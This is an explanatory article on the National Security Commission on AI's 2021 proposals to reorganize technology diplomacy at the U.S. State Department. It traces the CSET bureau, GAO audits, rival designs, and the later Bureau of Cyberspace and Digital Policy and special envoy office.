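# The National Security Commission on AI's 2021 Proposals for Technology Diplomacy at the U.S. State Department

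## The Commission and the problem it saw at the State Department

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, or the Commission) was a temporary advisory body that Congress created in 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop artificial intelligence and use it for national security. Most of its advice concerned the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and research funding, but some concerned technology diplomacy, meaning diplomatic work on the rules, supply, trade and security of technologies such as AI, 5G mobile networks, quantum computing and biotechnology. In its final report of March 2021, the Commission told the President and Congress that nobody at the State Department was clearly in charge of that work. It proposed reorganizing the Department, training diplomats in technology and forming a coalition of allied democracies.

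### Origin, members and reports

Congress created the Commission through Section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, the yearly law that sets defense policy. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) described Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who then chaired a House subcommittee on emerging threats, as the key lawmaker behind the provision. The Commission's wide mandate, as listed in NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report, includes national competitiveness, research investment, workforce training, the risks of military use, ethics and data standards. The list does not mention diplomacy by name, and the nearest item is "trends in international cooperation and competitiveness."

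Members of Congress appointed twelve of the fifteen commissioners and the executive branch appointed the other three. In his *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* (2018), Donald Trump welcomed the Commission but objected that a body with so many congressional appointees could not constitutionally sit in the executive branch, where the law had placed it. His administration would therefore treat it as an independent entity, outside the departments it advised.

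Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the Commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The commissioners, none of whom was a career diplomat, also included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google, along with scientists, investors and former officials.

The commissioners began work in the spring of 2019. Their final report was originally due in October 2020, according to the briefing slides *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), but the date later moved to March 2021. They began making recommendations before then, arguing in NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations*, the first of three quarterly memos in 2020, that holding ideas back for another year would not serve the national interest. The second memo, NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* (2020),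 came out in July. It has a section on the State Department and describes the Department much more fully than the final report does.

The commissioners submitted the final report on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Schmidt, Work and colleagues' *Final Report* (2021) runs to 756 pages, with sixteen chapters in two parts. Part I covers defense, intelligence and the government's own technical staff. Part II covers the wider technology competition: talent, research, patents, microchips, export controls and, in Chapter 15, diplomacy. The chapters give the argument and the main recommendations. Annexes called Blueprints for Action list the detailed steps for each agency and for Congress, so readers need them to check whether the government later did what the Commission advised. NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints*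 has a Blueprint for every chapter except the fourth, on autonomous weapons. The appendices also include draft legislation and a table of recommended funding.

Schmidt and Work warned in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." Most of what they then asked for concerned the Pentagon, the White House and domestic industry. NSCAI's *Executive Summary* has one sentence on the State Department, which calls for it to be "reoriented, reorganized, and resourced" to lead diplomacy in emerging technologies.

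### The layout of the State Department

The Secretary of State heads the Department and sits in the President's cabinet. Two deputy secretaries rank next. One is the Secretary's general second-in-command, and the other, the Deputy Secretary for Management and Resources (D/MR), is in charge of budgets and organization. In 2021, six under secretaries ranked below them, each responsible for a group of related bureaus, such as those for economic affairs or for arms control. The bureau is the basic working unit. It has its own staff and budget, and an assistant secretary usually runs it. Regional bureaus manage relations with a part of the world and guide the embassies there, while functional bureaus manage a subject such as trade or human rights.

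Some officials work outside this hierarchy. A special envoy or coordinator handles a single issue, often from a small office close to the Secretary. Such a post is quick to create, but a later secretary can close it just as easily unless Congress has written it into law. The U.S. Department of State used this model for its Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology, which opened in January 2023 as the Department's focal point for technology competition and cooperation with allies. An ambassador-at-large holds an ambassador's rank without being posted to a particular country. The appointment requires the Senate's consent, which gives the holder more standing with foreign governments and Congress than an envoy chosen by the Secretary alone.

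Where an office sits in the department's reporting structure has practical effects. Suppose a partner government is about to buy a 5G network from the Chinese firm Huawei. The economic bureau sees a trade question, the cyber coordinator a security question and the human rights bureau a surveillance question, while the regional bureau worries about the overall relationship with that country. A memo to the Secretary normally needs the agreement of every bureau with a stake in it. If two bureaus under the same under secretary disagree, that under secretary can settle the matter. If they answer to different under secretaries, the dispute must go to a deputy secretary or to the Secretary, whose time is scarce, so it may wait.

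The reporting line also affects a bureau's budget, since its request competes first with those of its neighbors under the same superior. It affects access too, because rank helps decide who attends a White House meeting and which foreign minister will take a call. An office also tends to adopt the outlook of the official above it, so one reporting to the arms control under secretary would treat AI mainly as a weapons and security problem, while one reporting to the economic under secretary would treat it mainly as a matter of markets. The case for a single technology under secretary made in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defense and foreign policy, was that the post would give equal attention to economic, security and political interests, improve coordination, and give the subject more stature.

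### The diagnosis

Near the end of Chapter 15, NSCAI's *A Favorable International Technology Order*, the Commission wrote that there was "no clear lead for emerging technology policy or diplomacy" within the State Department. It said that the Department had trouble making strategic decisions about technology as a result, and that allies "regularly express uncertainty" about which senior official to approach on AI, 5G, quantum computing or biotechnology.

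In its July 2020 memo, NSCAI found technology policy spread among the Secretary's Science and Technology Adviser, the Office of the Coordinator for Cyber Issues, the regional bureaus, and the parts of the Department that handled economic affairs, arms control and human rights. A separate office ran scientific cooperation with other countries, and only some embassies had science and technology counselors. The under secretary for economic growth, Keith Krach, was writing a strategy to keep the American lead in technology and build a network of like-minded states, while the office of the under secretary for arms control was publishing papers on AI and autonomous weapons. The people working on technology had no common superior below the Department's top leadership.

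The scattering of the work is well documented, but there is less evidence that it did damage. The commissioners did not name an ally that had been confused, or a negotiation that had failed because no official was in charge. In their own memo, they described an informal AI Policy Small Group that had coordinated the bureaus since 2016 and contributed to the successful negotiation of the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. Forty-two countries adopted those principles in May 2019. So the Department could negotiate a text on AI without a single chief. That does not show the same arrangement would work for a long campaign over 5G, in which trade, security and aid officials have to act together and somebody has to decide what to give up. The Commission was mainly concerned with campaigns of this kind, and its argument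 is more persuasive there.

China prompted the concern, and it takes up more of the final report than any other foreign country, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. The commissioners believed that Beijing had combined diplomacy, technology exports and the writing of technical standards, which Washington still ran separately. A standard is an agreed specification, such as how a phone connects to a mast or how a camera system stores a face. Firms whose designs already fit the standard can sell at once, while their rivals must redesign or pay for patents. NSCAI cited a popular saying in China that ranks companies that make standards first, those that make technology second and those that make products last.

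As the memo describes it, each activity helped the others. Chinese policymakers had prioritized international standards bodies since at least 2015. Chinese diplomats signed agreements under the Belt and Road Initiative, Beijing's program of overseas infrastructure, that wrote Chinese technical standards into the projects. Chinese firms then built the networks, and some of their contracts gave them access to data on foreign citizens, which could help train better facial recognition. A country that had bought the system would find it costly to switch to another. The Commission saw no equivalent, holistic effort in the United States government, although it acknowledged in a footnote that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a plan for AI standards in 2019. In another footnote, the commissioners called one joint subcommittee of the two main international standards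 organizations among the most important technical bodies for AI, and noted that the State Department did not take part in its meetings.

The most easily quoted figure from this part of the Commission's work is a count of diplomatic missions, 276 for China and 273 for the United States. It comes from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Bley's *The new geography of global diplomacy* explains that the 2019 count covers embassies, consulates and permanent missions to international organizations, and that the American network had been the largest for decades. China's move into first place was newsworthy, but the gap of three posts is about one percent, and it was again three in 2024, at 274 to 271. The South China Morning Post's *China narrowly ahead of US in global diplomatic presence* cites diplomatic observers who cautioned that more missions do not necessarily bring more influence.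 The lead also varies by region. The Lowy Institute's *China beats United States top 2024 Global Diplomacy Index* gives China 44 posts to 27 in East Asia and 60 to 56 in Africa, with the United States ahead in Europe and in North and Central America. None of these counts shows how many diplomats at a post follow technology, which the Commission's argument needed, so American absence from standards meetings is better evidence for its case.

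Chapter 15 sets the Department's troubles inside a larger "authoritarian challenge" to the global technology order. NSCAI divided it into five elements:

- Western technology firms face growing competition for world market share.
- China gains leverage over countries that rely on technology and infrastructure it has built.
- Governments that are already repressive can tighten their rule with cheap digital tools.
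- Governments of democracies may be tempted to use the same tools in illiberal ways.
- Democratic allies may lose their cohesion as a bloc able to shape norms and standards.

These problems need different remedies. The first is largely commercial, and a foreign ministry can do only so much about it. The next three depend on what other countries buy and how they use it, so they call for aid, finance and persuasion in those countries. The fifth is ordinary diplomacy, where the lack of a known contact in Washington would do the most harm. Together, the five problems explain why the commissioners wanted one official to consider economics, security and human rights together, but they don't determine where in the Department that official should sit.

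### From recommendation to action

The Commission could not carry out its own recommendations because it had no power to create an office, move a budget or instruct a diplomat. The recommendations could become policy by four main routes, which differ in how long the result is likely to last.

Legislation is the slowest way to put the Commission's recommendations into effect, but also the most durable. The Commission worked hard at it, supplying legislative text that members of Congress could adopt with little change. Stefanik, who had been behind the Commission's creation, also promoted its advice in the House. The amendment log of the U.S. House of Representatives (2020) for that summer's defense bill lists a package of Commission recommendations under her name. By the time the Commission issued its final report, Congress had adopted a number of its proposals in the defense authorization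 act for fiscal year 2021. The defense bill suits the Pentagon better than the State Department, because the armed services committees write it, while the foreign affairs committees oversee American diplomacy.

A law can establish an office without funding its staff, because Congress provides money separately through yearly appropriations. NSCAI therefore asked in Chapter 15 for "targeted appropriations" for the Department's reforms and "significant, dedicated appropriations" for its international technology programs.

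The Secretary of State can also create, merge and move offices without a new law, though a later secretary can reverse those changes. Secretaries normally notify the congressional committees that oversee the Department, and a committee that objects can delay a change. The Department sent Congress a plan for a cyberspace and emerging technology bureau in June 2019, but Secretary Mike Pompeo did not approve the bureau until January 2021, in the last weeks of the administration. In July 2021 his successor, Antony Blinken, told a technology summit convened by the Commission that he planned to build up the Department's capacity for "cyber and tech diplomacy," as Peterson (2021) reported for AIP's science policy news service.

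The last route of influence is through the people who worked on or with the Commission. According to NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*, federal departments lent the Commission civilian and military staff, and congressional aides worked closely with it. Those staff later returned to their agencies or moved to new posts, and took the Commission's ideas with them. One commissioner, Jason Matheny, joined the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security. This influence is the hardest to trace, because an official who helped draft a recommendation can carry it out years later without citing it.

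## Where to put technology inside the Department: the Commission's plan and its rivals

The Commission set out its plan for the State Department in the July 2020 memo, a January 2021 draft of its final report, and the final report that March. Over those months it changed its position on the most disputed question, which was which official a new technology bureau should report to. Pompeo's State Department, both houses of Congress, another national commission and several former officials had their own plans, which differed from the Commission's and from one another.

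### How the Commission's plan changed

In July 2020 the commissioners asked the Secretary of State to set up a Strategic Innovation and Technology Council, a committee of senior officials within the Department. They gave it seven purposes, including steering money and staff toward technology competition, building partnerships with companies and allies, and writing AI goals into the Department's plans. They did not specify who would sit on the council or whether it could overrule a bureau.

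The commissioners also backed a bureau that the Department had already designed, the Bureau of Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies (CSET, unrelated to the Georgetown research center with the same initials). The Commission had endorsed it in an interim report in November 2019 and agreed with the Department that the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security should oversee it. In July it urged the Department and Congress to go ahead "without further delay." The commissioners argued that the bureau would give AI a clear home and give the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies a diplomatic counterpart for their work with allies. But the tasks they had in mind went well beyond security. They included protecting intellectual property, development aid, joint research, and helping allies screen foreign investment, most of which an arms control official would not normally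 supervise.

By January 2021 the council had dropped out of the plan and a single official had taken its place. In the draft, NSCAI recommended five immediate steps. Two of them, posting technology officers abroad and adding AI to diplomats' training, concerned people. The other three concerned structure and money:

- The D/MR, the deputy secretary for management, would make the reorganization a priority, direct planning and budgets for technology diplomacy, and take a lead role in the international technology strategy that the Commission wanted the government to write.
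- The Department would hurry to staff and fund the CSET bureau, whose head would report to the Deputy Secretary or to the D/MR.
- Congress would add money, both for more diplomats and for the Department's programs on AI and emerging technologies.

The request for money went against recent White House policy. As the commissioners had pointed out in July, the administration had proposed cutting the Department's budget by more than a fifth in each of the previous four fiscal years, although Congress had never agreed to the cuts.

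The new reporting line was the largest change. The commissioners said it was meant to help coordination across the Department, but did not explain why they no longer wanted the arms control under secretary in charge. They kept the bureau's focus on security.

A later stage would follow these steps. "Eventually," the D/MR's role would pass to a permanent Under Secretary for Science, Research and Technology, or State/Q, who would bring the scattered offices together. In a footnote, NSCAI listed what State/Q should absorb:

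- the Center for Analytics, a data office that the Department had set up in January 2020
- the Coordinator for Cyber Issues
- the Science and Technology Adviser's office
- the bureau that handles oceans, the environment and science
- the most important work of the CSET bureau

The list omits the economic and human rights bureaus, although the Commission had counted both among the places where technology policy was scattered. State/Q would have had the scientists, cyber diplomats and data analysts, while digital trade and internet freedom would have stayed elsewhere. The commissioners may have meant the list as a minimum, since the footnote's wording is "should include."

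The Science and Technology Adviser's office came out of an earlier attempt to solve the same problem. In 1999, the National Research Council recommended an adviser and a comprehensive approach to science and technology in foreign policy. Congress then ordered the Department to create the post, and the office dates from 2000, according to the State Department's inspector general. An adviser cannot give orders to other bureaus, which may be why the Commission was making a similar complaint two decades later.

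NSCAI's published summary of the final chapter kept the diagnosis and called on the Department to redesign its "internal structure, focus, and culture," but left out the list of steps. The January draft is therefore the source for the D/MR's role, the bureau's reporting line and State/Q. State/Q was probably still in the final version, since *A State Department for the Digital Age*, published three months later by the former senior diplomat Ferial Ara Saeed (2021), said the Commission had recommended a new under secretary for all technology issues.

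### The CSET bureau and its auditors

The bureau the Commission wanted to build on already had a difficult history. Much of the detail comes from two reviews by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy* (September 2020) and GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy* (January 2021).

The Department opened an Office of the Coordinator for Cyber Issues in February 2011, inside the Secretary's own office. According to Saeed, Secretary Rex Tillerson wanted to move it under the economic under secretary in 2017, and critics objected that security would get too little attention. Under Pompeo, the cyber office instead reported informally to the Under Secretary for Arms Control from mid-2018, and the plan the Department sent to Congress in June 2019 would have made this arrangement permanent. The plan called for a new bureau with 80 full-time staff,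 a budget of $20.8 million and an ambassador-at-large in charge. The staff would come from the cyber office and from the arms control bureau's office for emerging security challenges.

Eliot Engel, the Democrat who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, blocked the plan because he thought the bureau was too narrow. Pompeo approved it anyway on 7 January 2021. The Commission's January draft describes the bureau as already "launched," but GAO reported on 28 January that the Department had not yet created it.

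In its first review, GAO asked whether the State Department had involved the other agencies that do cyber diplomacy. Officials at the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury all told GAO that the State Department had not involved them and that they had not known of the plan. State Department officials confirmed this, called the bureau an internal matter, and added that the other agencies had not consulted them either when setting up cyber offices. GAO accepted that the law did not require consultation but still saw a risk of overlap, because these agencies also run cyber programs abroad. Two parts of Homeland Security, for example, had held an exercise with Israel on protecting aviation from cyberattack. GAO recommended that the State Department involve the other agencies, and the Department refused.

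Asked during the January 2021 review for the evidence behind the design, the Department provided briefing slides, an action memo for the Secretary and some related correspondence. The slides, from June 2018, laid out four options. Three would have given both cyber and digital policy to a single under secretary, either the economic, the political or the arms control one. The Department chose the fourth, which split the work by assigning security to arms control and the digital economy to the economic side.

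The Department's slides listed three drawbacks of the split. It did not align the work cleanly under one bureau, it could make coordination harder where economic questions had a cyber component, and it would make it harder for two principals to agree on a position. GAO found nothing in the memo or the notice to Congress on how the Department would address these drawbacks. It also found no analysis to support the staffing and budget figures, and no evidence of the detailed review the Department had promised in the slides. The Department answered that the cyber office had worked under the arms control under secretary since mid-2018 without coordination problems. GAO could not check this because the Department had not supplied contacts in the other bureaus.

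GAO criticized the Department's records for giving no good grounds to think the bureau's design would work, but it did not conclude that arms control was the wrong home for the bureau or that the bureau would fail. The criticism is awkward for the Commission, which urged speed in July 2020 and again in January 2021, after GAO's first review had come out. Separating security and economic work is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's complaint that technology work was scattered. Moving the bureau up to a deputy secretary would have led to faster decisions when the two sides disagreed, but it would have left them in separate places. The commissioners gave no evidence for preferring that arrangement to the other three options on the slides.

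### The competing designs

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a national commission on cyber strategy, had also proposed a version of the bureau in March 2020. The House passed an early version of its own bill, the Cyber Diplomacy Act, in the Congress of 2017–18. Another version won committee approval by voice vote in March 2019 but never reached the floor, and the House passed a third in 2021. Saeed published her proposal that June. Thompson and Bate (2021) replied to her in August in *The Right Way to Structure Cyber Diplomacy* and defended the House bill. Both had worked for the Solarium Commission, and Bate was also a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

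| Design | Subject | Head | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department's CSET bureau, 2019–21 | Security of cyberspace and emerging technologies | Ambassador-at-large | Under Secretary for Arms Control |
| Solarium Commission, 2020 | Cyberspace and emerging technologies | Assistant secretary | Under Secretary for Political Affairs or higher |
| House's Cyber Diplomacy Act, 2021 | Cyberspace, including its economic and human rights sides | Ambassador-at-large | Under Secretary for Political Affairs or higher |
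| NSCAI's draft, first stage | Security of cyberspace and emerging technologies | Ambassador-at-large | Deputy Secretary or D/MR |
| Saeed, 2021 | All technology policy | New under secretary | D/MR |

In June 2021, the Senate passed its Innovation and Competition Act, which would instead have added a Technology Partnership Office under a Senate-confirmed "ambassador-at-large for technology," as Peterson reported.

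### Security or economic scope

The case for a security bureau is better than its critics allowed. In its notice to Congress, the Department argued that cyber threats belonged with its other international security work, that the bureau would coordinate more easily with the national security agencies, and that it would build technical expertise over time. Officials regarded the digital economy and internet freedom as separate subjects, with their own bureaus that already had the relevant expertise. Even Saeed, who opposed the plan, granted that deterrence is an important part of cyber security and that arms control officials understand deterrence. A bureau with one purpose is also easier to run, and its head would not have to weigh a security warning against an export deal before passing the warning to superiors.

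That reasoning holds for state-sponsored hacking, and perhaps for military AI. It is much weaker for the other issues that "emerging technologies" covers. Under the Department's plan, the economic bureau would have kept internet governance, digital trade and data privacy, and the human rights bureau would have kept internet freedom. The same three offices as before, one of them renamed, would have handled a dispute over a foreign government's purchase of Huawei equipment. Gregory Meeks, Engel's successor as committee chairman, objected for this reason, saying that the bureau could not have coordinated the security, economic and human rights sides of cyber policy. The House bill would have put all three in one office.

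Saeed went further, arguing that the contest with China was chiefly economic and political, and that officials trained in arms control would reach for bans and restrictions by habit. She thought the State Department would then side with costly new controls on American business in debates with other agencies. She compared asking arms control specialists to handle the use of AI for domestic surveillance to asking democracy experts to handle hypersonic missiles. She had advised both the economic and the arms control under secretaries, so she knew both cultures firsthand. But she overstated her evidence when she wrote that the two GAO reviews had confirmed that arms control specialists were neglecting economic and political interests. GAO had found only a lack of consultation and a lack of supporting analysis.

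Thompson and Bate agreed that a security-only bureau was a mistake. They also warned against designing a bureau around competition with China, because such a bureau might suit the present but fit badly in later decades, when the main threats could be different. Their warning was about designs for a cyber bureau in general, but it applies with some force to the Commission, whose case for reorganizing the Department depended heavily on China.

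### One office or many

Saeed counted more than a dozen bureaus working on technology policy, under five different under secretaries, none of them a technology expert. She thought Congress was moving a few functions around or adding new layers, while the problem began with the working staff. She wanted to put all the technology work under one under secretary, using the Department's large country desks as a model. Officers for political, economic and security affairs on those desks share information daily, so they take account of each interest before the desk presents its position.

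The analogy is attractive but imperfect, because a country desk covers one country, while an under secretary for technology would cover AI, biotechnology, telecommunications, hypersonic missiles and much else. Officials who understand one of these fields may have little to tell those who work on another.

Thompson and Bate replied that cyberspace and emerging technologies called for different kinds of work. American policy on cyberspace was largely settled, they argued. Successive administrations had wanted an open and secure internet, and the remaining job was to carry out that policy by winning votes at the United Nations, joining with allies to blame attackers, and helping other countries defend their networks. The United States had yet to decide what it wanted on emerging technologies. They thought one leader in charge of both would have two very different missions and too few resources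 for either.

They also pointed out that emerging technologies eventually become established. Advanced robotics might need close diplomatic attention for some years and then become a routine industrial matter that the ordinary bureaus can manage. Nuclear technology already has an expert home in the nonproliferation bureau, and nobody proposes to move it. They proposed a new bureau for cyberspace alone and, for everything else, more money and better links among the existing bureaus. Even the cyber bureau would need careful boundaries, they argued, and the work closest to keeping the internet open and secure should move first. They would therefore have moved investment in foreign communications networks into it and left e-commerce where it was.

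Prescott (2021), in *Elevating Science and Technology Policy at the State Department*, also doubted the value of concentration. She argued that the Department had historically confined science and technology to specific offices and people, which limited their use in foreign policy, and she wanted to spread the expertise throughout the building. Her diagnosis is nearly the reverse of the Commission's, but the two are compatible if the Commission's concern is read as decision-making authority and Prescott's as the distribution of expertise.

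Thompson and Bate's plan is weak because it gives nobody the lead on emerging technology. They quoted the Commission's finding that the lack of a lead hindered strategic decisions, but proposed to leave AI and quantum computing with the bureaus that already had them. Allies unsure whom to call about quantum computing would still not know. The Senate's ambassador for technology would have met that need, because one senior official with the standing of Senate confirmation could take the calls and lead the talks without moving any existing bureau. But an ambassador with a small office can represent a policy abroad and may still struggle to settle disputes inside the Department, since the economic and arms control bureaus would keep their own staff and superiors.

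Later experience supports consolidation, at least for cyberspace. The Department gathered its cyber work into the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in April 2022, and GAO found that the change better positioned the Department to achieve its goals. Nobody has tried Saeed's full version, so it is still unclear whether one office can handle all technology.

### How high the office should report

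All the designs except the Department's own placed the new office above the arms control under secretary or outside that official's control. The House bill of 2019 would have had the cyber office report for its first four years to the Under Secretary for Political Affairs or someone more senior, and after that to any "appropriate Under Secretary" or someone more senior. Its sponsors apparently thought a high position would protect a young office that bigger bureaus could otherwise ignore or deprive of resources. The Commission's plan similarly put a deputy secretary in charge during the reorganization and an under secretary afterwards.

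The proposals differed over which deputy secretary should oversee technology. Saeed favored the D/MR, the Department's third-ranking official, whose job already combines policy and management. She noted that under secretaries usually report to the Secretary but do not all get equal attention, so a technology chief would do better under a deputy who had time for the subject. Thompson and Bate preferred the other deputy secretary because administrations had often left the D/MR's post empty, and a new bureau reporting to a vacant office would struggle from the start. Saeed had partly anticipated this objection. She wanted Congress to require every administration to fill the post, but that would need a law and the Senate's cooperation on each nominee. The Commission's draft allowed the CSET bureau to report to either deputy, but it relied on the D/MR alone for the wider reorganization, which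 a vacancy would have badly hurt.

The law also limits the rank of whoever runs the office. Thompson and Bate explained that it allowed the Department 24 assistant secretaries and six under secretaries, and they saw little interest in Congress in raising either number. The Solarium Commission had first asked for an assistant secretary, but the House bill got around the limit by giving the job to an ambassador-at-large with equivalent rank. State/Q and Saeed's under secretary had no such option, so either would have required amending the State Department Basic Authorities Act or giving up one of the six existing under secretary posts. A Secretary of State who liked the Commission's plan could therefore start its first stage at once, with a deputy already in office and a bureau under an ambassador-at-large, but would need Congress to finish the plan.

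## How far the plan shaped the new bureau and the special envoy's office

Antony Blinken became Secretary of State in January 2021, less than three weeks after Pompeo approved the CSET bureau, and chose not to build it. On 13 July, at the Commission's Global Emerging Technology Summit, he said he had asked his two deputy secretaries, Wendy Sherman and Brian McKeon, how to "elevate and institutionalize" cyber and technology expertise across the Department. Peterson (2021), in *Secretary of State Tony Blinken Sets Out Vision for Global Technology Diplomacy*, quotes him recalling that in the Obama years he had needed scientists in the room just to tell him whether he needed scientists in the room. He wanted to leave his successor "clear leadership, lines of authority, organizational homes" and talent at every level.

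### What Blinken built

By the time of the speech, the Department had begun to correct the faults GAO had found in Pompeo's plan. In May and June 2021 it consulted senior officials from Defense, Commerce, Homeland Security, the National Security Council and the Office of the National Cyber Director, something it had refused to do a year earlier. It also assessed its gaps in staff and skills, and spent months reviewing evidence with people inside and outside the Department. GAO credits its two reports with prompting these steps.

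In October 2021 Blinken announced a Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP) and a special envoy for critical and emerging technology, both subject to congressional approval. He said the structure would bring "greater leadership and accountability," according to PubKGroup's *State Dept. to Create Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy*.

The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP) opened in April 2022. It took over every position in the cyber coordinator's office and in the economic bureau's division for international communications. A Senate-confirmed ambassador-at-large ran it and reported to the deputy secretary. The first was Nate Fick, a former cybersecurity executive. GAO counted 37 staff in the cyberspace security unit, 37 in the communications policy unit (which covered 5G, telecommunications licensing and supply chains) and six in the digital freedom unit. A fourth unit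 handled planning, communications and foreign aid programs.

The Department gave CDP $18 million and 92 positions in fiscal year 2022, and $21 million the year after. Blinken's broader bureau started with less money than Pompeo had wanted for security work alone. In the CHIPS Act of 2022, Congress created a separate fund of $100 million a year for five years for secure telecommunications and semiconductor supply chains, and CDP later received part of it.

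Congress wrote CDP's responsibilities into law in December 2022, through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the provisions used language from the Cyber Diplomacy Act, the House bill that competed with the Commission's plan.

The Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology (S/TECH) followed on 3 January 2023. Its job was to coordinate policy and deal with foreign partners on biotechnology, advanced computing, AI and quantum technologies, according to the State Department's *Establishing the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023). In that announcement, the department named Seth Center as Deputy Envoy to build the office but did not name an envoy. S/TECH reported to the deputy secretary through CDP's ambassador. It was always small, and in mid-2025 it had only five civil servants and some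 Foreign Service officers.

### Three tests of influence

A reform can resemble an earlier recommendation without having been influenced by it. The case for influence is stronger if the reform matches the proposal, if a document or a person connects the two, and if no one else had already asked for the same thing. A match with a proposal that only the Commission had made would therefore be much stronger evidence than a match with something Congress had wanted for years.

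In July 2020 the Commission wanted the new bureau to report to the Under Secretary for Arms Control, but by January 2021 it wanted the bureau under a deputy secretary. The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP) reported to the deputy secretary, which matches the Commission's later position.

The evidence linking the Commission's plan to the new bureau and the special envoy's office is weak. Blinken announced the review at the Commission's summit, and McKeon, one of the two officials he put in charge of it, held the D/MR post that the Commission had wanted to direct the reorganization. But a secretary seeking advice on how to organize the Department would naturally turn to his deputies, and the consultations with other agencies had begun two months before the summit.

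The Solarium Commission and the House bill had also called for a high reporting line, and a deputy secretary was senior enough to satisfy both. The old cyber office had formally belonged to the Secretary's office, so a senior reporting line was partly a return to earlier practice. The AI Commission's only claim to influence is that it named this exact level some months before Blinken chose it. Its proposal may have affected his decision, but the same outcome was likely without it.

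No secretary of state has created State/Q, the permanent under secretary for technology that the Commission proposed. The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP) did absorb the cyber coordinator's office, as State/Q was meant to do. But it also took in digital trade policy and some work on internet freedom, which the Commission had left out of State/Q, so its scope was much closer to the House bill's than to State/Q's.

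The plan's influence on the division of labor between CDP and S/TECH is harder to judge. The Commission had wanted one bureau for cyberspace and emerging technologies, but Blinken created two offices. Two months before his announcement, Thompson and Bate had argued for a separate cyber bureau, though without a new office for emerging technologies. S/TECH looks like a version of the Senate's ambassador for technology, but its envoy lacks Senate-confirmed rank and works through the head of a cyber bureau.

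Still, S/TECH addressed the Commission's complaint more directly than CDP did. The Commission thought allies lacked a clear contact on four subjects. S/TECH covered AI, quantum computing and biotechnology, and CDP covered 5G. An ally might still have had two offices to contact, but both reported to the same ambassador.

### Seth Center and the case for influence

The best evidence for the Commission's influence is Seth Center's career. He was a senior advisor to the Commission and led the writing of its final report, according to a speaker's biography, Constellation Research's *Seth Center*. The report criticized the fact that nobody was in charge of emerging technology. Center then worked at the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to continue the Commission's work. He opened S/TECH as Deputy Envoy and later took charge of emerging technology as Acting Special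 Envoy.

The State Department's announcement confirms Center's appointment but describes his earlier career only as extensive experience in national security and technology policy. The evidence for his role in the final report therefore comes from the biography, which is specific and plausible, but which Center or his office probably supplied.

His mission also reads much like the Commission's program. The State Department's *Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* assigned S/TECH to lead planning for "integrated international technology diplomacy" and to carry out an international strategy that would strengthen American competitive advantages. The Commission had asked for an international technology strategy of that kind.

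It is less clear whether Center helped create the office. Blinken announced the envoy's post in October 2021, fifteen months before Center began staffing the office. The biography also says that Center served on the Department's Policy Planning Staff and helped develop its strategic framework for cyberspace and emerging technology, but it gives no dates. If he did that work between the Commission's final report and the October announcement, he may have influenced the office's design from inside the Department. If he did it later, he mainly influenced what S/TECH did once it existed.

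### The case against

Pressure for a cyber bureau predated the Commission's interest in the subject. The House had passed a cyber diplomacy bill before the Commission existed. The Solarium Commission's proposal came four months before the Commission's memo on the State Department, and C4ISRNET's *a key commission recommends federal cyber needs to be reformed* (2020) reported that it used the CSET bureau's name. GAO was also pressing for evidence, so the secretary would have faced much the same demands without the Commission's report.

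The Commission also backed the security-focused CSET bureau, but Blinken built a bureau with economic and human rights units, as Engel, Meeks and other critics of CSET had wanted.

The evidence that the Commission shaped CDP is weaker than the evidence that it shaped S/TECH. Nearly every feature of CDP had another sponsor, and the features that only the Commission wanted did not appear. For S/TECH, the Commission probably helped to make the case for such an office, since few others had made emerging technology, as distinct from cyberspace, so central to their criticism of the Department. The main exception was the Senate's bill. Center, who ran S/TECH, also came from the Commission.

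### GAO's review of the new bureau

GAO published its review of CDP in January 2024. It checked the reorganization against eight practices for government reform, including clear leadership, an implementation plan and workforce planning, and found that the Department had addressed all eight. Its findings about Pompeo's plan had been much less favorable.

The eight practices measure how well the Department managed the change and show little about results abroad. GAO's evidence of benefits came largely from the Department's own officials. One said that an ambassador could meet more senior foreign officials than before. GAO noted that Fick had led the American delegation to a meeting of G20 digital ministers in India in August 2023, and Fick said that a session on cyber policy at that year's conference of American ambassadors had been full. Officials also credited the Department's diplomacy and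 technical help for Nigeria's 2022 decision to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty on computer crime. But CDP opened only in April of that year, so the older offices probably deserve much of the credit.

Costa Rica is a better example of what a combined bureau could do. The Department advised the country on its 5G network, hoping it would choose trusted suppliers. In March 2023 it also announced $25 million in cybersecurity aid, after ransomware attacks disrupted Costa Rica's health care, tax and customs systems. Before 2022, the economic bureau's communications division and the cyber coordinator would have handled these two jobs separately. When GAO wrote, officials expected the contracts with trusted suppliers to go through, but they were not yet final.

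Some of the old overlap remained. Officials told GAO that the Department deliberately shared responsibility for cyber issues among bureaus and sorted out roles case by case. For instance, CDP's digital freedom unit and the human rights bureau both worked on free speech and internet access. GAO did not assess S/TECH's performance, so its review does not show whether a small envoy's office could lead on AI.

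### The reorganization of 2025 and 2026

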